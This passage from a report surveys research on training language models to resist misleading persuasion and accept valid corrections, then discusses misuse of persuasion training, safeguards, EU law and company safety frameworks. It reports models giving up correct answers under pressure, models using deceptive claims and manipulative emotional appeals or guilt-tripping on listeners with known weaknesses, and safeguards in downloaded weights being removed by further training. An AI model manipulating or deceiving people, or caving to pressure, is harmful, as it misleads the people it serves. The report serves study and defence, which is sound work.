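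The cost of each kind of mistake depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple rule for this. If a is the starting accuracy, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k the share of right answers that it gives up, then challenging every answer changes accuracy by:

change = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Challenges raise a model's accuracy if its initial accuracy, a, is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects when challenged and k is the share of its right answers that it abandons. For the pliable model this break-even point is 50%, so it loses accuracy because it starts at 60%. For the discerning model the break-even point is 89%. A model that is usually wrong can therefore gain from agreeing with everyone, as long as people argue for the right answer whenever it makes a mistake.

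### Persuasion-Balanced Training

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues proposed a way to train for both goals in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. Their method, Persuasion-Balanced Training (PBT), gets its examples from debates between language models:

1. Two models answer the same trivia question. Suppose it asks who sang the theme song of the James Bond film *Goldfinger*. One model suggests Elton John, and the other correctly says Shirley Bassey.
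2. The models try to persuade each other. The conversation branches into a tree, because the software continues it from several alternative replies instead of only one.
3. The software checks which branches end in the right answer.
4. It compares replies from different branches. A reply that leads to the right answer becomes the preferred one, and a reply that leads to a wrong answer becomes the rejected one.
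5. Preference optimisation trains a model on these pairs.

The same question can provide both kinds of lesson:

| Model's current answer | The other model argues for | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirley Bassey | Elton John | Keeps Shirley Bassey | Switches to Elton John |
| Elton John | Shirley Bassey | Switches to Shirley Bassey | Keeps Elton John |

Resist-only training uses pairs like the one in the first row, and balanced training uses both kinds. Because the trivia questions have known answers, the method doesn't need a judge to rate the arguments, but it also doesn't check them. Agreeing is still the preferred reply if the other model writes that the singer was "definitely" Shirley Bassey without giving any evidence.

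Resist-only training reduced the misinformed rate by 45.69 percentage points, and balanced training reduced it by 38.13 points, about five-sixths as much. The balanced models did best overall on data that mixed misleading and corrective arguments. The training debates were between models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but the resulting pairs also worked for a model with 70 billion, so producing the data takes much less compute.

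The method also helped teams of models. When a stronger and a weaker model debated without this training, which one answered first determined whether the team performed like the stronger or the weaker one. After balanced training, the order mattered less, and the stronger model more reliably improved the weaker one's performance. The team tests covered only trivia and common-sense questions.

### DuET-PD and Holistic DPO

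*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* introduces DuET-PD, which tests both skills with 1,300 multiple-choice questions on professional subjects and 946 on safety. A model that answers correctly gets three messages in favour of a plausible wrong option, while a model that answers wrongly gets three corrective messages. Each message asserts an answer, then either repeats the assertion or supports it with one of six techniques, such as evidence, expert opinion or an appeal to fear. Language models wrote nearly all the messages.

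After three misleading messages, GPT-4o's accuracy on the professional questions was 27.32%, but this figure also counts the questions it got wrong at the start. On these questions, it gave up 51% of its correct answers and accepted 85% of corrections. On safety questions, it gave up only 12% of its correct answers but accepted 26% of corrections.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on half of the questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote replies that politely refuted the misleading messages, and replies to the corrective messages that thanked the writer and explained why the new answer was better. Each message produced two preference pairs. One favoured GPT-4o-mini's reply over Llama's own, and the other favoured the correct option when the question was repeated. The Resist training data had only the refutations, while the *Holistic DPO* data had both kinds of reply.

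These are the results on the other half of the questions after three messages, averaged over the seven versions. The last column is the gap between the previous two, in percentage points.

| Model | Correct at the start | Correct answers given up | Corrections accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Professional knowledge** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 51.1% | 85.3% | 34 |
| Llama, untrained | 37.4% | 96.7% | 98.7% | 2 |
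| Llama, told to be cautious | 37.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 4 |
| Llama, Resist | 36.5% | 6.6% | 14.4% | 8 |
| Llama, Holistic | 37.5% | 73.5% | 89.4% | 16 |
| **Safety** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 12.5% | 26.3% | 14 |
| Llama, untrained | 72.0% | 94.2% | 71.7% | −23 |
| Llama, told to be cautious | 72.0% | 81.1% | 87.3% | 6 |
| Llama, Resist | 90.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1 |
| Llama, Holistic | 89.0% | 14.0% | 70.3% | 56 |

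The untrained Llama resembles the pliable model in the invented example, and the Resist version resembles the stubborn one. On safety questions, Holistic DPO raised accuracy after misleading persuasion from 4.21% to 76.54%, and the model still accepted corrections at about the same rate as before. About 15 points of that rise came from better starting accuracy rather than better resistance. The correction rate is less certain than the others because the trained model had only about 50 wrong safety answers left to correct.

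On professional questions, the balanced model still gave up nearly three-quarters of its correct answers, and its accuracy after misleading persuasion rose only from 1.25% to 9.93%. A Resist version trained on 40% of the data accepted 50% of corrections and gave up 24% of its correct answers, a gap of 26 points, which was larger than that of any Holistic version. This doesn't prove that stopping resistance training early is better, because the gap tends to be largest for models that change about half of their answers. But it suggests that much of the training's effect on these questions was to change how willing the model was to switch answers, not how well it judged when to switch.

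Lee's rule shows why a single accuracy figure can hide this. If someone contradicted every answer, the untrained Llama would finish the professional questions with 63% correct, almost as many as the Holistic version's 66%, because it is usually wrong and benefits from giving in. On safety questions, the Resist version would finish with 90% correct and the Holistic version with 84%, because the model is usually right. Balanced training on safety is easier to justify if honest corrections are more common than attacks, because with corrections alone the Holistic version reaches 96.7% and the Resist version 90.2%.

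### Later tests of the balance

*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) compared the two balanced methods with R-FT, another form of fine-tuning, on 800 medical questions. After a wrong answer, the model received valid clinical evidence. After a correct answer, it faced pressure without evidence and was supposed to keep its answer.

| Training | Corrections accepted | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
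| DuET-PD | 98.01% | 35.69% |
| Persuasion-Balanced Training | 78.43% | 68.38% |
| R-FT | 59.69% | 90.00% |

The methods rank in opposite orders in the two columns. The DuET-PD version accepted nearly every correction but evidently also gave in to pressure, much as it did on professional questions in its own test. R-FT has the best overall score, although it rejected two-fifths of valid corrections. If the overall score counts every question equally, R-FT can reach 90% only if at least three-quarters of its initial answers were right, so the score would depend mostly on resistance.

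Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models with DPO to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or both. They used four sets of questions. The pressure came from a user who suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", and the evidence was a reference note supporting the right answer.

On a fact-checking dataset, training Llama-3.1-8B only to resist false arguments reduced the share of correct answers it gave up by 32.9 percentage points, but it also reduced the share of wrong answers it corrected after seeing the evidence by 53.7 points. Training it both to resist false arguments and to accept valid corrections reduced the share of correct answers it gave up by 26.4 points and left the share of wrong answers it corrected almost unchanged. On questions about obscure people and things, this joint training substantially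 improved both rates.

But joint training failed to improve both skills in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. The results were worst for Qwen3-8B, which gave up only 17% of its correct answers before training but gave up more on three of the four datasets afterwards. A developer whose model already resists pressure well may therefore make it less resistant by adding this training.

The two behaviours may be hard to separate because they use some of the same parts of the network. Ma and colleagues ranked individual neurons by their influence on each behaviour. On one dataset, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons were the same for both, depending on the model. The comparison conversation had no follow-up message, so some of the overlap could come from neurons that handle any follow-up. Ma and colleagues also found that pressure and evidence shift the models' internal activity in similar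 directions. This second finding is weaker evidence, because Lee abandoned a related measure after it gave similarly high values for randomly shuffled labels.

A similar trade-off appears in much larger models without any of this training. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added suggested answers to factual questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions from the user, and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, Opus adopted 27% and Sonnet 98%. Opus therefore looks much better on a test of resistance alone.

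Half of the suggestions were correct, so a model that adopted only those would have a 50% adoption rate for both kinds of source. Neither model was close to that. However, Shapira and colleagues argue that a model should be judged by the evidence it had, not by whether its answer was right. By that standard, following a reliable textbook is reasonable even when the textbook is wrong, and Opus rejected suggestions too often.

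### What the model learns

A model can pass these tests without understanding any of the arguments. It might have learned to keep its first answer when confident and change it when unsure. This would work fairly well in both PBT and DuET-PD, because models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, and both tests use misleading arguments against right answers and corrective arguments against wrong ones. A model might also have learned to recognize the style of the training messages. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, for example, every reference note was helpful and every "Are you sure?" was misleading, so a model could succeed by looking for the words "reference note".

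DuET-PD avoids that shortcut because its misleading and corrective messages have the same format and use the same techniques. But on its safety questions, a model could use a different shortcut and pick whichever option looks most cautious, regardless of the arguments. This may explain why Holistic DPO did so much better on safety than on professional knowledge. Questions where the cautious option is wrong would test this explanation.

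Other tests could distinguish the three explanations:

| Test | If the model judges arguments | If it trusts its first confidence | If it recognises a style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue for a second wrong answer when its first was wrong | It rejects the new answer | It switches if it was unsure | It switches if the message looks like a training correction |
| Compare good and bad arguments on questions where it was equally confident | It accepts more of the good ones | It treats them alike | It treats them alike if they have the same style |
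| Present the same argument in an unfamiliar style | Its response stays the same | Its response stays the same | Its response changes |

Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, ran a test close to the one in the top row. Their models took a quiz in which they saw simulated contestants' answers. When a model's first answer was wrong, the contestants sometimes gave the right answer and sometimes a different wrong one. When the contestants were right, a small Llama model corrected 44.1% of its errors before supervised fine-tuning and 94.5% after. But when the contestants gave another plausible wrong answer, fine-tuned models sometimes did worse than untrained ones. The fine-tuned models seem to have learned mainly to copy the other contestants.

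GRPO with a reward for the correct final answer gave smaller but more even improvements. When the contestants gave plausible wrong answers, Qwen-14B kept 57.7% of its correct answers, up from 54.0%, and corrected 16.7% of its errors, up from 13.9%. The contestants gave no reasons, so these results show whose answers a model adopts rather than how it evaluates arguments.

Confidence only partly explains why models give up correct answers when challenged. In Lee's experiments, a user told the model "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model's initial confidence predicted fairly well which correct answers it would give up, scoring 0.75 to 0.80 for Qwen3-4B on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet Qwen3-4B still gave up 11.3% of the correct answers in which it had been at least 90% confident. Confidence is also not always a good guide. In *How Overconfidence in Initial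 Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that models become more confident in an answer because they chose it, and that they give too much weight to advice that contradicts them.

Untrained models also respond strongly to style. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), Kim and Khashabi found that a casual but assertive rebuttal changed models' answers 84.5% of the time, whether the change was for better or worse. Models were also more likely to accept rebuttals with better reasoning.

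The DuET-PD results show that the reasons given for a correction can matter little. Seven open models accepted 84% of corrections when the persuader just repeated the answer and 83% when it gave evidence. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, evidence raised the share of accepted corrections by 7.7 percentage points, but it also raised the share of correct answers given up by 8.7 points, so it made these models easier to persuade but no better at telling valid corrections from false arguments.

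The wording of a message can be tested separately from its content. Before any training, the models in Ma and colleagues' study corrected 7 to 15 percentage points fewer errors on average when the same note began with "I think" instead of "Here is a reference note". Some of this difference is sensible, because a reference usually deserves more trust than a user's opinion. Shapira and colleagues therefore also varied a source's stated past accuracy, and models followed the source more as its accuracy rose. When the user and a trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. It made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, which suggests the models weren't simply trying to please the user.

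*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) gives the model a user's unsupported claim and a passage that point to different answers, neither of which is the model's original one. Its final answer shows whether it followed the user, followed the passage or kept its original answer. But the passages are deliberately false, and the test counts following them as success. It therefore measures whether a model uses the passage it is given, which is useful when the passage is more up to date than the model, but it can't show whether the model recognises a bad source.

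A test of whether models accept valid corrections also needs comparable false ones. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) added a hesitant user hint naming the right answer to 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. After reinforcement learning, a Qwen model accepted 79.6% of these hints and a Mistral model 64.8%. Because the user gave no reason, these rates could reflect either good judgement or deference. LLaMA2 accepted more of the hints with ordinary step-by-step reasoning than after reinforcement learning (75.2% compared with 72.1%), but with ordinary reasoning it was poor at resisting wrong hints.

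### Room to reason

The length of the model's reply can change the result of a test even when the message stays the same. Lee challenged Qwen3-4B's answers to general-knowledge questions and limited its reply to either 96 or 1,024 tokens before asking for a final answer:

| Maximum reply | Correct answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
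| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

The user gave no new information, so the corrections came from the model checking its own work. A developer who tested only short replies would conclude that challenges are slightly harmful, and might train the model to ignore them.

Short replies also made the two behaviours harder to separate. Lee trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to predict which wrong answers it would correct. With short replies, this classifier also helped to predict which correct answers the model would give up. With long replies, it did not improve on predictions from the model's initial confidence alone. Lee also tried to prevent the model from giving up correct answers by altering its internal activity while it answered without reasoning. The share of correct answers given up fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers corrected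 also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%.

These results come from small models and a single challenge that contained no argument, so they may not hold for detailed persuasion. They do suggest letting a model check an argument during training as well as testing. Song and colleagues' most accurate GRPO models reasoned freely before answering and were rewarded only for the final answer. Requiring and rewarding a structured internal debate did not improve accuracy or make the models less sensitive to the other contestants.

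## Misuse of persuasion training and the safeguards against it

Suppose a fire service trains a persuader to get tenants like Dev to buy a carbon monoxide alarm. It needs written scenarios, a simulated listener and a reward for raising the listener's willingness to buy. Someone with other aims could reuse all of this after changing a few lines of text:

| Who trains the persuader | What it argues for | What the listener rates |
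|---|---|---|
| Fire service | Buying a £20 alarm | Willingness to buy |
| Retailer | Buying a £90 alarm that works no better | Willingness to buy |
| Fraudster | Paying a deposit on an alarm that doesn't exist | Willingness to pay |
| Propagandist | Believing that the government hides deaths from gas boilers | Agreement with the claim |

In every row, the reward is the last rating minus the first, regardless of how the goal affects the listener. The penalty that Wei and colleagues added for misaligned tactics would hinder the fraudster, but anyone running the training can set its weight in the reward to zero.

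Defensive research also carries a risk of misuse. A developer can train an assistant to keep its correct answers by pitting it against a persuader that keeps finding new arguments. This makes the assistant harder to mislead, but it also trains the persuader to argue for falsehoods.

### Small open models

The computing needed to train a persuasive model is cheap. Training ToMAP took about 22 hours on five graphics cards, which would cost around $220 at an assumed rent of $2 per card per hour. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that a model with 8 billion parameters could persuade people as well as a much larger one, but only when a reward model built on GPT-4o picked its replies.

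A company that runs a model on its own servers can read suspicious conversations and close accounts, but it can't do either once someone has downloaded the model's weights. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that releasing weights may allow "the removal of any safeguards" trained into a model. Further training can also remove safeguards unintentionally. When Wei and colleagues taught persuaders with clean demonstrations and then trained them on belief shift again, most of the improvement disappeared.

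Fine-tuning services fall in between, because the customer supplies the training data but the company still hosts the model. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, according to Fortune (2025).

### Refusing a goal and avoiding a tactic

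*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models refuse to persuade people for harmful ends, and how they behave if they accept. OpenAI's o1 drafted the tasks, and human annotators removed the implausible ones. This left 472 unethical tasks, such as financial scams and spreading misinformation, and 100 ethically neutral ones. In each task, the persuader received its goal and the true facts, such as the real quality of a product it was selling. GPT-4o played the listener for up to 15 turns.

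Human annotators counted a refusal only if the model named the ethical problem, declined to take part and kept declining when the user persisted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the unethical tasks, while Mistral-7B accepted most of them. Commercial models generally refused more often than open ones, but Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, refused more often than GPT-4o.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each model's use of 15 unethical tactics from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present) on the tasks that the model accepted. People who checked these scores found 92.6% accurate. Most models relied mainly on deceptive information and manipulative emotional appeals.

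Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at refusing bad requests, but it used unethical tactics unusually heavily in the tasks it accepted. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training teaches models to turn down bad requests but not to behave well once they have agreed to one. They may be right, but the comparison isn't quite fair because each model's score covers only the tasks it accepted, so Claude's comes from a smaller and probably different set of tasks. Claude also judged its own conversations.

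The results for neutral tasks avoid most of the first problem, and they are more worrying for legitimate businesses. Liu and colleagues gave the listeners personalities such as anxious, gullible or averse to conflict, and told the persuader about these weaknesses in only some of the conversations. The scores for two tactics rose sharply when it knew:

| Persuader and tactic, neutral tasks | Weakness hidden | Weakness known |
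|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, manipulative emotional appeals | 1.29 | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guilt-tripping | 0.70 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, manipulative emotional appeals | 0.47 | 1.07 |

A seller who gives a model customer profiles to make its pitch more relevant could therefore get more manipulation without asking for it. Pressure had a smaller effect. Deadlines or penalties for failing raised GPT-4o's average score across all the tactics from 0.24 to 0.29. Telling the model that the persuader would benefit from success made almost no difference (0.25).

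No people took part as listeners, so these results show what persuaders try but not whether it works. The models tested are also old. Among newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always refused to coerce in a study by Smith and colleagues, but Claude Opus 4.6 argued for conspiracy theories in experiments by Costello and colleagues, often using false claims. Wei and colleagues also cite Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, in which Claude Opus 5 used misaligned tactics to get better prices from suppliers. Models still seem to refuse some kinds of manipulation much more reliably than others.

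### Campaign texts and sales calls

The best-documented political use is text messaging. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, published days before the US midterms of November 2026, describes chatbots that can hold thousands of conversations a day with voters. Campaigns give them approved material and instructions for engaging people. The chatbots record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used them although he called himself "personally pretty against AI" and wanted to restrict new data centres. He said the chatbots were another way to make people feel listened to.

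In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), the head of Akillion, a company that supplies such chatbots, said that many of his clients were running for office. Some people in the political texting business expect the technology to transform campaigning, while others think political texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

These systems mostly seem to be prompted rather than trained to persuade. But a campaign that stores thousands of conversations has much of the data it would need to train one. It would lack ratings from before and after each conversation, but it could instead reward the model when someone promises to vote or makes a donation.

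Widespread use doesn't show that the texts change votes, and a campaign would find it hard to test whether they do. At the 1.7% reply rate mentioned earlier, even a 10-point shift in everyone who replied would average only 0.17 points across everyone contacted. If final attitudes vary with a standard deviation of 15 points after adjustment for starting views, as they did in the UK experiments, the campaign would need to survey about 120,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. It would do far better to randomly assign only the people who reply, either to the persuader or to a neutral chat. If the 10-point effect is real, a few dozen people per group might be enough.

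Baidu's insurance seller is the clearest case of a company training a model on simulated persuasion and then using it with real customers, although its higher sales may have had other causes. Fraudsters and covert propagandists have little reason to publish their results, so their use of these methods is much harder to measure.

### What each safeguard can reach

| Safeguard | On a company's own servers | On a downloaded model |
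|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Stops requests that look harmful | Further training can remove it |
| Audits of tactics | Can find problems before or after release | Depends on whoever trains the model |
| Screening of replies | Can block a message before the listener sees it | The user can leave it out |
| Disclosure | The company can build it in | Depends on the user or the law |
| Withholding data and reward models | Limits what outsiders can copy | Makes training a good persuader more expensive |

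Refusal training depends on the model recognising a bad purpose. Liu and colleagues made this fairly easy by telling the persuader the truth about the product. A real fraudster would tell the model that the product exists and is a bargain, so the request would look just like an honest retailer's.

Audits can catch manipulation that refusals miss, because audits examine the conversation instead of the request. They should include listeners with known weaknesses, since models behaved worse with such listeners. But counting manipulative tactics is a poor way to measure harm, so Google DeepMind (2026) recommends measuring both how often a model manipulates and how well the manipulation works. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, telling a model to manipulate made it use far more manipulative tactics but didn't make it more persuasive.

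Screening persuasive models for false claims is hard because they make so many claims. In the most persuasive conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues identified, models made 22.5 claims on average, of which 30%, or about seven, were inaccurate. A screen that caught 90% of the inaccurate claims would still let through about two in every three conversations. If it also wrongly blocked 5% of the accurate claims, it would block slightly more true claims than the number of false ones it missed. A model can also mislead using only true claims, as GPT-4o did in the conspiracy experiments.

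Disclosing that a persuader is an AI might even help it persuade, since people in the studies that Tomaino describes were easier to persuade when they thought they were talking to an AI. Telling people who is paying for the conversation, and what the payer wants, might put them more on guard than an "AI" label. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI has also backed C2PA, a standard for recording where digital content came from. Such records are mainly useful for files like images and videos, and would do little for someone texting with a chatbot.

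Withholding data is the only safeguard in the table that can hinder someone training a persuader in private. The reward model in the UK experiments learned from tens of thousands of conversations with people, which would be expensive to collect again. A simulated listener costs less but may be a poor substitute, although people preferred the sales pitches of El and Zou's model, which was trained with simulated listeners, more often than not.

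### European law

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances. Both bans have applied since February 2025 and cover small models as well as large ones.

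The fraudster's persuader could well fall under this ban, though fraud is already illegal. A campaign chatbot that moves voters with mostly true claims probably would not. A regulator would also need to show how the conversation affected someone's decision, and researchers needed thousands of participants and a control group to measure such effects. Building a persuader solely for scientific research is legal because the Act exempts such systems.

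The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers the most capable models. Signatories must always treat harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyber attacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025).

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold suits weapons and cyber attacks better than persuasion, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model's size affected its persuasiveness only modestly. Training Llama-3.1-8B took less than a tenth as many calculations as the threshold.

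### Company frameworks in December 2026

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all assess harmful manipulation, but only Google DeepMind gives it a capability level in its main safety framework. Version 3.1 of that framework, from April 2026, defines the level as a model able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". These changes must also lead to additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and sets no numerical threshold, so it is unclear whether a 10-point shift in opinions about housing policy would count.

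Google DeepMind would need a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it released a model that reached this level to the public. The company recommends protecting the weights against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, but without the stricter measures it wants for models that could automate AI research. It reasons that manipulation causes harm more slowly and that society can defend itself. Google DeepMind itself decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it can waive the weight protections if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, criticises this reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

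OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, but removed it in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that "Persuasion risks will be handled outside the Preparedness Framework". OpenAI relies instead on its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. To stay in the framework, a risk now has to be "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable".

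Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI treats persuasion as ordinary and reversible, and he doubts that it will stay that way as models improve. In the comparison with expert debaters, most of the change in people's attitudes had faded within a year, which partly supports OpenAI. But some decisions, such as a vote or a bank transfer, can't be undone when the opinion behind them fades.

Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version of the rules was on the way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 version.

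OpenAI does cover manipulation in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in the EU and California. It lists election interference and influence operations among the risks. It sets three capability tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, for which OpenAI is "still in the early stages of developing an approach". The company thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing before it. That is reasonable for influence operations, which involve many accounts and may not show up in a test of one conversation. But a developer can't monitor anyone who runs a downloaded model.

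Anthropic makes a similar split. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for persuasion. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. The policy mentions manipulation mainly as something a misaligned model might do on its own initiative, and states that "our Usage Policy and societal impacts research address other concerns". According to its list of voluntary commitments, Anthropic assesses harmful manipulation under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

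### Publishing the methods

Liu and colleagues argue that researchers must share findings about unethical persuasion in order to reduce it. Helen Margetts, one of Hackenburg's co-authors, similarly says in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* that such research is needed to understand the effects on democracy. Publishing the findings also warns well-meaning developers. A company that trains a sales assistant on completed sales may not expect the assistant to start inventing evidence, and the Old Bailey experiments give the company a reason to check for this.

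The argument against releasing these materials is that they also help people who want to do harm. Wei and colleagues have released their code, and a fraudster would need only the part that rewards belief shift. Liu and colleagues published code and data for research but promised to share sensitive resources only with approved researchers. Their tasks describe scams and the weaknesses of the people targeted. Someone testing a model's refusals needs this material, but a persuader could also practice on it.

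Withholding code and data while publishing the findings would prevent less misuse than it seems to. In the UK experiments, telling a model to present facts and evidence made it 2.3 points more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. This gain is as large as the one the reward model gave the Llama models, and anyone can copy the one-sentence instruction from the paper. However, a campaign might well have tried this instruction without reading any research.

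The case for restricting access is strongest for reward models trained on human data and the conversations used to train them. These are expensive to recreate, and they are the only training materials so far that have clearly made models more persuasive to people. Researchers working on defences could apply to use them. Keeping the training algorithms secret is harder to justify, since GRPO and DPO were already public and widely used for other purposes.
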